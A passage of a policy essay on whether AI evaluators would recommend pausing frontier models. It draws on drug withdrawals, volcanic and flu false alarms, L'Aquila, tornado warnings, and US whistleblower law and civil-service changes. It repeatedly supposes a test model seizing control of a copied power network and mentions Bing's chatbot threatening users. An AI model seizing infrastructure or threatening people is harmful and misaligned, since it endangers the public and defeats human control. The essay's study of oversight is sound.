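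Other countries are also slow to withdraw harmful drugs. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured the time from the first report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal of the drug by a company or regulator. The median was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. In 39% of cases, only one country withdrew the drug. Some of the delay was surely reasonable, since a single report seldom justifies a withdrawal. The study also suggests that regulators don't always wait for proof, since 71% of the withdrawals rested on nothing stronger than case reports about individual patients.

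Cancer drugs are a closer comparison. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and requires it to confirm the benefit later. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 uses of cancer drugs approved this way. By August 2024, the FDA had confirmed 102, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years overall and 7.3 years where the confirming trial had not begun at the time of approval.

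Some approved uses of drugs stayed on the market for months or years after the confirming trial failed, although a company applying for the first time with a failed trial would have little hope of approval. Others stay on the market because the trial is late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 of them past their deadline.

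Fear of blame is only part of the explanation. A patient who is doing well on a drug loses more when the FDA withdraws it than someone who has never taken it loses when the FDA doesn't approve it. But the difference between how the FDA handles approvals and withdrawals is large, and it fits the view that officials avoid whichever act people will notice. The FDA can refuse a new drug just by asking for better data, while withdrawing an old one makes news.

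### Permission for AI, or a power to interrupt it

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider a permission rule, under which a developer would need a government's approval before training or releasing an advanced model. The alternative is for governments to let developers go ahead but keep the power to interrupt them, as the European Union does.

Under a power to interrupt, the evaluator whose test model seized control of a copied power network would have to persuade a director, and then a minister, to stop a product that already has a release date. Under a permission rule, the evaluator could write to the developer that its application is incomplete. If the other developers' models had the same problem, a pause could happen without anyone recommending one, because the agency would not have approved any of the models yet. Blame would also shift, because an official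 who let a dangerous model through would have signed the approval.

Under the FDA's 60-day rule, if Kelsey had missed a deadline, Merrell could have begun selling thalidomide without anyone at the agency deciding to allow it. The American executive order of June 2026 is weaker than that rule, because it gives the government no power to refuse a model.

It also matters which activity needs permission. Merrell never got approval for thalidomide, but it had handed out more than 2.5 million tablets to American doctors as a clinical trial. Nearly 20,000 patients took them, and the FDA later linked deformities in 17 American babies to the drug. An AI developer that needed permission only for release could likewise keep using a dangerous model internally, perhaps to build the next one. Requiring permission before training would close that gap, but officials would have to judge a model that did not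 exist yet and so could not be tested.

Approval could also make a later interruption harder, because an agency that had approved a model would have its own decision to defend. The American and British institutes have been careful not to certify models as safe, so a bad result after release does not embarrass them. To address this problem in medicine, academics and journal editors proposed giving safety monitoring to an office independent of the people who approve drugs.

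### Who should have to prove what

A permission rule requires the developer to show that a model is acceptably safe, while a power to interrupt usually requires the government to show that the model is dangerous. If the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for a new kind of model, the side with the burden of proof loses.

Those who fear over-regulation have a good case against putting that burden on developers. Huber argued that the earlier a government regulates something, the less it knows about the benefits. The people who once campaigned to ban vaccination probably gave little thought to eradicating smallpox. Early regulators can also easily overestimate the danger, because there are no injuries to count yet. Few of the customers who would have gained from a product complain, because they don't know what they have missed.

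Getting approval also costs money. In Huber's example, a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests and would earn $19 million never reaches the regulator, however safe it is. Such costs favour big products and, in AI, would probably favour the biggest companies. Regulating new risks more strictly than old ones can also make life more dangerous. For example, the United States required advance approval for new nuclear plants but only set standards for burning coal.

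The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took the argument further in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He pointed out that a rule against any activity that might cause serious harm would also forbid regulation, since keeping a useful product from people can harm them too. He concluded that the rule gives no direction.

Several writers on AI have made similar demands for evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting a highly committal policy. A pause would be among the most committal AI policies. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI because no past data exist to check them. No developer can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every possible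 use, so a strict enough burden of proof would turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting for evidence favours whoever controls it. AI companies know the most about their models and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Past experience may also be a poor guide to a new danger. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

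Casper and colleagues also showed how easily a reasonable demand for evidence can become a delaying tactic. Their example was a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". For AI, they proposed that governments start with rules about how developers work, such as requirements to document and report risks, because these rules produce the evidence that regulators lack.

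That is a persuasive answer to anyone who opposes testing and reporting for lack of evidence, but it doesn't justify a pause, which restricts what developers may do. The tobacco industry's record also doesn't show that any particular AI danger is real, because companies ask for more evidence even when a danger is imaginary.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side expects to lose by waiting. If a pause would delay modest improvements by a few months and a release could do irreversible damage, the developer should bear the burden of proof. The case for this is much weaker if the model would soon save many lives. Isakov and colleagues' work on drugs suggests that using one standard for everything is a mistake, and governments could apply that lesson to AI by shifting the burden when the evidence changes. The government would have to justify interfering with most models, but after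 a test result like the one in the power network example, the developer would have to show why release was still safe.

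## What happened after false and missed alarms in other fields

If staff lose more by raising a false alarm than by staying silent, past emergencies should show that officials who demanded costly precautions that proved needless lost their jobs, while most of those who failed to warn of a real danger kept theirs.

Scientists who monitor volcanoes, epidemics and earthquakes have both raised false alarms and failed to warn of real dangers. They advised evacuations and vaccinations rather than a halt to an industry, so the comparison with AI is loose. The well-documented cases are also the famous ones, because false alarms that were quickly forgiven rarely get written about in detail. These cases can show how officials come to be blamed, but not how often.

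### Two volcanoes

La Soufrière is a volcano on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean. Earthquakes there became more frequent in 1975, and on 8 July 1976 the volcano exploded unexpectedly. This was the first of 26 explosions over nine months, which threw out old, cold ash and rock. Scientists worried that fresh magma was rising and could cause a far more violent eruption. According to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015), a report of "fresh glass" in the ash, a sign of new magma near the surface, set off a public quarrel among the experts. The report later turned out to be wrong.

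Haroun Tazieff, then France's best-known volcanologist, insisted that no magma was coming and nobody needed to leave. Claude Allègre, his superior at the Paris institute that monitored the volcano, thought the danger was real. The decision belonged to the prefect, the French state's representative on the island. "The most alarmed scientists prevailed," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eruption Roulette*, and on 15 August the prefect ordered about 70,000 people to leave their homes. Robert Brousse, a volcanologist from mainland France, had arrived only two days earlier, according to *Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe* (de Vanssay, 1979).

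People stayed away for four to six months. The big eruption never came, and nobody died. But Komorowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the evacuation cost about 60% of Guadeloupe's annual economic output. They also describe lasting bitterness in Basse-Terre, the evacuated capital, whose economy the evacuation helped to ruin. Many islanders still think it was unnecessary.

The evacuation was probably a good decision all the same. Komorowski and colleagues report a later analysis that combined the observations available in 1976 with probabilities supplied by a panel of experts. It put the chance of a magmatic eruption at the end of August 1976 at about 40%, and the chance of no eruption at about 50%. The experts knew the outcome, but that should have made them less alarmed. A 40% chance of a possibly devastating eruption easily justifies moving 70,000 people, so the islanders' verdict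 looks like outcome bias.

The public lost trust in scientists as a group, but the individuals who had raised the alarm did not fare badly. Instead, Allègre removed Tazieff, who had been right, from a post. Both later became government ministers. The crisis even brought in more money for monitoring and research, according to SwissEduc's *Guadeloupe and Martinique*.

Nine years later the Colombian government faced a similar choice and waited. Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano, had shown signs of unrest since November 1984. Scientists realised that an eruption could melt the ice and send mudflows into the valleys below, where the town of Armero stood. They produced a preliminary hazard map in October 1985 but could not say which day the volcano would erupt. Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, concluded that the government was unwilling to accept the economic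 or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

The volcano erupted on 13 November, two days before officials were due to review Armero's emergency plan. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs the last hours. A priest reassured people in Armero at a six o'clock mass, and radio announcements reportedly told them to stay calm and indoors. At about seven, members of the regional emergency committee went to the Red Cross to ask that Armero and two other towns be ready to evacuate. That night mudflows buried Armero, and about 23,000 people died in the disaster.

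The government had reason to fear a false alarm. If it had evacuated Armero in September, it would have had to keep the whole town away from home for two months while nothing happened, and it would have looked as foolish as the prefect of Guadeloupe until the evening of 13 November.

Many survivors blamed the government, but it was hard to blame any one person. Voight attributed the disaster to accumulated human error, including the late hazard map, unprepared local authorities and a general reluctance to act on uncertain information. When dozens of people have each delayed a little, investigators are unlikely to trace the missing warning to any one of them. In the model of an official who fears blame, this corresponds to a low value of *a*, which makes staying silent safer for the official.

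### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 a new flu virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 450,000 Americans. One soldier died, 13 fell ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. By March, nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else.

The decision on what to do next is unusually well documented because the government's health secretary later asked two Harvard professors to reconstruct it. For *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) interviewed most of the people involved and recorded which mistakes they had feared making.

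Staff at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for infectious diseases, expected blame either way, and one called it "a no-win situation". If they vaccinated everyone and no pandemic came, people would accuse them of raising a false alarm and wasting public money. If a pandemic came and people couldn't get a vaccine, millions would be angry.

The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a number at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everybody. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked when they should stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to people, and got no answer.

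David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that described the odds they had left unstated as a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating the whole population. He wrote that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

Sencer's superiors were also more afraid of missing a pandemic than of preparing for one that never came. David Mathews, the health secretary at the time, told Neustadt and Fineberg that a government couldn't tell voters after a pandemic that it had done nothing because the odds were only 2% or 5%. One of President Ford's advisers called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head", because if Ford rejected it, someone would leak it. By writing it, Sencer had made it almost certain that investigators could trace a missed danger to the president. The leaders' fear of missing a pandemic, in an election year, was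 the opposite of what the sceptic expects.

Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in under three months. The pandemic never came. On 16 December officials suspended the programme because some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that can be fatal. Vaccination seemed to make the syndrome 11 times more likely. The risk was only about 1 in 105,000, however, and the risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million.

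The gamble was less reckless than it looks. Neustadt and Fineberg describe the odds against a repeat of 1918 as very long, "a two percent chance of a two percent chance", or 1 in 2,500. Mathews had warned the budget director that such a pandemic would kill a million Americans. At those odds, giving everyone a perfect vaccine would save 400 lives on average, at a cost of about $340,000 each in 1976 money. The vaccine's unforeseen side effect would kill about 100 people. A real vaccine would have saved fewer people, but the calculation also leaves out milder pandemics, which were much more likely.

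Stockpiling the vaccine would have kept much of the benefit without exposing healthy people to side effects. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more than they had to in March and for not planning how they would reconsider the decision. An agency recommending an AI pause could make the same mistake if it didn't say what evidence would end the pause.

Sencer lost his job the following February. Ford had lost the election, though the vaccinations had hardly featured in the campaign, and the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, wanted his own people. *Califano Comes In*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, gives several reasons for replacing Sencer: he had run the CDC for more than ten years, swine flu had made him less effective, and it was a convenient time for a change.

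Sencer's removal looked like a punishment because of how it became public. Califano's deputy had told Sencer privately that he would be replaced. Three days later, Sencer and Califano were both at a televised meeting about flu vaccine when a wire service reported the news. Califano took Sencer aside and they talked against a wall in full view of the reporters, who assumed they had just seen him fired. Sencer's colleagues were appalled, and one leading epidemiologist said he had been "canned for doing his job".

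Sencer is the sceptic's best example of an official losing his job over a false alarm, though a new administration might have replaced him anyway. He didn't change his mind about the risk. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, he and Millar, a former colleague, argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. But officials who saw the news that night may well have drawn a different lesson, whatever Califano's real reasons for replacing him were.

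The vaccine injured people who would otherwise have been healthy. A needless AI pause would not paralyse anyone, but it would cost companies far more than $135 million.

### The 2009 flu pandemic and the late alarm over Ebola

In April 2009 another new flu virus appeared, and in June the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, declared a pandemic. The decision was up to its director-general, Margaret Chan. An emergency committee advised her, and WHO kept its members' names secret.

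Most people who caught H1N1 did not need hospital treatment. A year later, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of politicians from across Europe, condemned the response in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010). They complained of wasted public money and "unjustified fears", judged that WHO had vastly overestimated the danger, and suspected that drug companies had influenced the decisions.

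A committee of outside experts judged WHO less harshly. It was chaired by Harvey Fineberg, one of the two professors who had studied the 1976 programme. Its report, published as WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence of misconduct or commercial influence, and argued that critics should judge WHO only by what it could have known at the time. Early figures from Mexico had been alarming. Of 899 patients in hospital with the virus, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. The committee did find faults, including the secrecy about the advisers, which was meant to protect them from outside pressure but led people to conclude that WHO had something to hide.

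Chan's career did not suffer. She won a second term in May 2012 as the only candidate, with 88% of the votes, according to KFF's *World Health Assembly Elects Margaret Chan For 2nd Term As WHO Director-General*. The public may also have been less angry than the politicians. *Public views of the UK media and government reaction* found little evidence that people in Britain thought their government had overreacted.

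The punishment for this false alarm was mostly bad publicity, but even that seems to have affected WHO's next decision. When Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, WHO waited until August to declare an emergency, although the scale of the epidemic had become clear in May or June. CMAJ (2015), a Canadian medical journal, described WHO as still "smarting" from the criticism over flu. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which reviewed WHO's response, called the delays "significant and unjustifiable".

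Fear of another false alarm was one of several causes. The Daily Maverick reported that the panel also pointed to poor risk assessment, a culture suited to small technical projects, and concern that a declaration would damage the affected countries' economies. A second panel, of 19 specialists, saw internal memos. According to the NZ Herald, these showed that WHO feared criticism if Ebola turned out to be as mild as the 2009 flu and did not want to upset African leaders. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

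The memos are better evidence for the sceptic than Sencer's removal, because they record officials hesitating to raise an alarm for fear of criticism. They also suggest that leaders can make officials hesitate without sacking anyone. WHO staff had little reason to fear raising an alarm too late, since the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel blamed no individuals for the late declaration and Chan stayed until her term ended in 2017.

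### The L'Aquila trial

In early 2009 small tremors frightened people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. The government's Major Risks Commission, a panel of experts, met on 31 March to discuss them. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told the public that the tremors posed "no danger". Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

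Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. According to Eos, an earth science magazine, the prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring residents. In 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. Physics World reported that the judge, in a 943-page explanation of the decision, accused them of taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the head of the Civil Protection Department.

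In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It cleared him in 16 of the deaths but not the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. A year later Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals, ruling that the six had committed no crime, as INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* records. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

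This is the harshest punishment in any of these cases, and it followed a missed danger. Even the acquitted scientists spent years facing prison. An official who knew only about L'Aquila and Sencer would conclude that missing a danger is the riskier mistake.

But the courts convicted De Bernardinis for a reassuring statement that people remembered, not for keeping quiet. Sencer, too, had committed himself to a definite position. The many Colombian officials who kept putting off an evacuation had not, and neither had the WHO staff who waited to declare an Ebola emergency. In these cases, people were personally blamed much more for statements that were too alarming or too reassuring than for saying nothing.

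An evaluator at an AI institute who cared only about avoiding blame would avoid the word "safe" as carefully as the word "pause". The American and British institutes refuse to certify models, which protects them from the kind of blame that fell on De Bernardinis, but they face no comparable pressure to recommend a pause when the evidence supports one.

### Whether people ignore warnings after a false alarm

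Officials may also hesitate for a reason unrelated to their careers. If a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning, people may die, and a conscientious official should take that into account.

The best data come from tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three-quarters of them are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in areas with different false alarm rates, controlling for other differences. They estimated that tornadoes caused 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. They also estimated that a fall in the national false alarm rate had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

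Two years after they published these results, tornadoes killed many people in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings had been false. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a local forecaster, James Spann, who has no doubt that the false alarms cost lives. The National Weather Service reached a similar conclusion about the tornado that devastated Joplin, Missouri, the same year. Forecasters now miss more tornadoes than they used to.

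Other research has found less harm from false alarms. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people on the Carolina coast after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened it in the summer of 1996. They found that a needless evacuation for Bertha had little influence on whether people left before Fran. More recently, *Cry Wolf Effect?* used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and concluded, contrary to earlier research, that forecasters may worry too much about complacency.

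These findings may be compatible, because people can react to false alarms without being aware of it. In another tornado survey, a county's true false alarm rate did not predict what residents believed the rate was, but it did predict how they responded to warnings. If people are unaware of how they react, Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures are a better guide to the effect of false alarms than what people say in surveys. The findings may also differ because a hurricane gives people days to watch the forecast and decide for themselves, while a tornado warning may give them only minutes.

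An adviser who recommends a pause has a much smaller audience than a weather forecaster. If the first recommendation looks mistaken, a minister who remembers it could immediately dismiss the second, however the public feels. An institute therefore has good reason to be careful with its first alarm, but not to stay silent about a serious danger, because its credibility protects no one if it never issues a warning.

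Tornado forecasters also raise false alarms constantly and keep their jobs. Each warning is little more than an interruption to people, everyone knows that most warnings are not followed by a tornado, and it is obvious when a tornado arrives without a warning. An AI pause would be rare and expensive, and the institute recommending it would have no record of earlier pauses to cite.

Events also show whether a warning about a natural hazard was right, which may never happen with a warning about AI. Forecasters usually learn within the hour whether a tornado has formed. La Soufrière calmed down in less than a year, and islanders all agreed that there had been no big eruption, but they were still arguing about the evacuation decades later. After an AI pause, the two sides might not even agree on whether the original models would have caused harm, because developers would have changed them during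 the pause and nobody could go back and release the old versions to find out.

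## Career risk for technical staff who recommend stopping

People blamed David Sencer for warning of a swine flu pandemic that never came. A leader can also punish an official just for speaking up, before anyone knows whether the warning was right or even after it has proved right. Careful testing makes an evaluator less likely to be wrong, but it doesn't protect them from a leader who didn't want the subject raised. It may even make punishment more likely, because a well-supported memo is harder to ignore.

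*Anticipatory silence* is withholding or softening advice because one expects to be punished or ignored. It can happen without anyone making threats or suppressing advice, and it leaves little trace. For example, an evaluator who has watched a model take over a copy of a power network in nine runs out of ten might put that figure in an appendix and leave the word "pause" out of the summary.

The most obvious risk for an evaluator who recommends stopping is dismissal. A manager can also move the evaluator to a duller project or promote someone else, and it is hard to prove that either is a punishment. Evaluators at testing institutes face two further risks. The American and British institutes test models with the companies' consent, so a company that dislikes a finding can refuse the next test, which would also hurt the evaluator's colleagues. These companies are also the most likely to offer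 the evaluator a better-paid job later, and recommending a stop could lose the evaluator that offer.

Fear of losing a future job may deter technical staff less than it seems. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator. Those who later joined private law firms had mostly been tougher on companies, presumably because winning hard cases showed their skill. Finding a dangerous flaw in a model could impress a future employer in the same way, but asking the whole industry to stop probably wouldn't.

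### Three officials who brought unwelcome news

On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters that Covid-19 would spread in American communities and might severely disrupt everyday life. President Trump had been saying that the virus was under control. Share prices fell, and Trump complained to his health secretary about the alarm she had caused. The next day he put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response, and Pence's office began to coordinate what government scientists said in public. Messonnier soon stopped appearing at briefings, though schools across the country had closed within a month of her warning.

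She kept her job for the rest of Trump's term, left the CDC in 2021 and later became dean of a school of public health. Her career survived, but she lost her audience just as her warning was proving correct, and an official who mainly wants a warning to be heard may find that worse than losing the job.

Reporting only test results, without recommending a pause, may not protect an evaluator's job. Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though she had made no recommendation. Hours earlier, on 1 August 2025, the bureau had published weak employment figures and cut its estimates for the previous two months by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump said the figures had been rigged to make him look bad, and gave no evidence. The commissioner doesn't compile the estimates, and the bureau revises them every month as late answers arrive from employers.

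Susan Monarez lost her job as director of the CDC in 2025, less than a month after starting. Michigan Public's *CDC director is out after less than a month* (2025) gives both sides' explanations. A White House spokesman said she wasn't "aligned with" the president's agenda and had refused to resign. Her lawyers said she had refused to approve "unscientific, reckless directives" and to fire health experts. She later told senators that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had wanted her to agree in advance to his advisers' vaccine recommendations, which Kennedy denied.

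The government accused McEntarfer of producing false figures. It objected to Monarez because she disagreed, without claiming that she had got any science wrong. Of the three cases, hers is therefore the clearest example of punishment unrelated to accuracy, although she was also the kind of senior appointee whom presidents expect to share their aims.

More junior staff have been punished too. Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts* reports that in the summer of 2025 at least two agencies put employees on leave after they publicly criticised the government's cuts to research, and that some later lost their jobs. Public criticism is a much bolder step than sending a memo to a director.

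### How many federal employees fear retaliation

The most recent broad survey suggests that many federal employees are afraid to report wrongdoing. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for a nonpartisan civil service, ran the survey in late 2025 and found that only 22.5% were confident they could report a suspected violation of a law, rule or regulation without retribution.

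The Partnership for Public Service's *Data Dashboard* explains that the scores count only positive answers, so the other 77.5% includes people with no firm view as well as any who were afraid. The low response rate is a bigger concern. Every permanent career employee could take part, but only 11,083 did, or roughly one in 200.

| Survey | People asked | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2018 | More than 63,000 staff at 16 federal bodies | Nearly 5,000 (under 8%) |
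| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2022 | 46,616 scientists at six agencies | 1,828 (under 4%) |
| Partnership for Public Service, late 2025 | All permanent career employees, about 2 million | 11,083 (about 0.5%) |
| American Society of Naturalists, June 2026 | Tens of thousands of members of scientific societies | Almost 1,000 |

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, cancelled the 2025 edition of the government's own survey, which usually drew about 500,000 replies. OPM has also questioned the Partnership's figures, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. One objection to the figures is that angry people are more likely to answer a survey about how their employer treats them. In Washington Technology's *Survey of 11,000 feds underscores 'layer cake of trauma'* (2026), the Partnership's chief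 executive, Max Stier, replied that most of those who left the government in 2025 had already gone, so the respondents could not have been its most disgruntled workers. This only partly answers the objection, because the angriest of those who remained could still have been the most likely to reply. The Partnership weighted the answers to match the workforce, but that doesn't correct for angrier people being more likely to respond.

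Surveys of scientists have the same weakness. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, let people answer its 2018 survey online, by phone or by post to protect their anonymity (Carter 2018, *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists*), but few responded. *New Survey Offers First Look into Science in the Trump Era* (Union of Concerned Scientists 2018) reported profound problems, though it found some agencies more hopeful. A survey four years later, under President Biden, found that scientific integrity had improved (Desikan and Carter 2023, *Getting Science Back on Track*), but PEER, a group that defends government whistleblowers, called its sample small and self-selected. If the improvement was real, scientists' fear depends a good deal on who is president.

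*A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (American Society of Naturalists, 2026), the newest of these surveys, covered ecologists, evolutionary biologists and marine scientists, many of them outside government. For the second year in a row, respondents described censorship and a chilling effect on their speech.

Surveys with low response rates could also understate fear, since people who fear retaliation have a reason not to answer questions about it. Better figures are unlikely soon, because in June 2026 OPM stopped running a standard government-wide survey and told agencies to run their own. The Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026) warned that leaders would find it easier to identify who had said what.

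The Partnership's question was also about breaking rules. A developer that releases a dangerous model in the United States may not be breaking any, so an evaluator could feel safe reporting a crime but still hesitate to recommend a pause.

### Why CAISI lost two directors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House removed Burns after four days. In Mitchell's (2026) milder account, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

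The most likely reason is that Burns had worked at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. None of these accounts mentions a safety finding, and four days was hardly long enough to produce one.

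Burns's removal shows that the White House was willing to overturn the choice of director, apparently because of Burns's past employer. That is awkward for a unit that needs people who understand advanced models, since many of them gained that expertise at Anthropic or one of its rivals. The removal isn't evidence, though, that the government punishes people for warnings.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a congressional committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify both departures. The letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) describes Fall's departure both as a resignation and as an ouster by the White House,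 and contains no evidence that a test result was involved.

Fall's departure is weaker evidence of political punishment than Burns's, but the vacancy it left matters. The department said in July that it expected to name a new director within weeks, yet ABC News reported that in November the head of NIST was still also serving as director. An evaluator who wanted to recommend a pause would have to persuade a part-time director to take the case to the Commerce Secretary, and would know that the last two permanent directors had served about three months combined.

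### What American law protects

Since 1978 federal law has forbidden managers to punish most government employees for revealing certain kinds of wrongdoing, including lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Congress strengthened the ban in 1989. In 2012 it made clear that the law covers employees who tell a supervisor or who report a problem as part of their job. It also added protection for those who reveal the censorship of technical information, if the censorship would lead to one of these harms.

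The evaluator with the power network result would have a reasonable claim. Courts decide whether a danger is substantial and specific by considering how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. By those criteria, evidence that an AI model can already black out a city is strong, and much stronger than a trend suggesting that models might escape human control in two years, although the trend could be the better reason for a pause.

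The law also excludes disagreements about lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes that the decision reveals one of the listed wrongs. Whether the AI industry should stop is clearly a policy decision. An evaluator is therefore better protected legally when reporting what a model did than when recommending a pause because of it.

Employees cannot reveal classified information to the press. They have to take it to an inspector general or another authorised recipient. The hacking tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 are part of a classified process. Even employees with a good case may wait years to win it. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling a reporter that staff shortages were endangering the public, and got it back in 2011.

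Some senior employees have recently lost much of this protection. On 3 June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, under a rule that had taken effect in March. *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026) explains that agencies can now dismiss these employees more or less at will. The employees can't appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. If they complain of retaliation for whistleblowing, their own agency investigates instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel, according to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*.

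The government has a serious argument for the change. The White House order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, notes that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said there would be no "loyalty tests" and that whistleblower protections would remain. But he also told reporters that agencies could remove people whose views interfered with their willingness to carry out the administration's lawful directives. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) described the order as letting the president fire those who fail to "implement and advocate for" his policies. Staff who recommended pausing AI would find it hard to present that as advocacy for a policy of American dominance in AI.

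Most evaluators probably aren't affected yet. About 97% of the posts are at or above the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, so the order is more likely to reach the managers who decide whether to pass on an evaluator's memo. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, found the Commerce Department among the five with the most posts on the list. He also found scientific jobs on the list, including epidemiologists at the CDC, and expected the government to add more posts later. The list gives job titles and position numbers but little explanation, and Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, reported in July that this had stymied efforts to work out its true scope.

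Unions and campaign groups have sued to stop the scheme. The courts are also considering the administration's bolder claim that Article II of the Constitution lets the president fire career employees regardless of civil service law. In October 2026 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, rejected that claim (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge allowed a challenge to the firing of an immigration judge on similar grounds (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). Bednar expects the Supreme Court to be less sympathetic to employees than the lower courts. Until it rules, evaluators can't know how much the law protects them, and cautious ones will assume it gives them little protection.

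*Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the administration also plans to make all federal workers sign agreements not to share "confidential" information. The American Federation of Government Employees, a union, said that under the new Schedule Policy/Career job category, people who once felt comfortable reporting mismanagement would be afraid to.

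Company employees have a different gap in their protection. Federal whistleblower laws for the private sector mostly cover particular subjects, such as financial fraud, and none was written for AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects some safety staff at the leading developers, but it is only a state law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect company staff and contractors who tell the government, Congress or their own managers about a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. It would not directly protect an evaluator at CAISI, but it could make company staff more willing to tell the evaluator what they know.

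### Why advisers might warn too much

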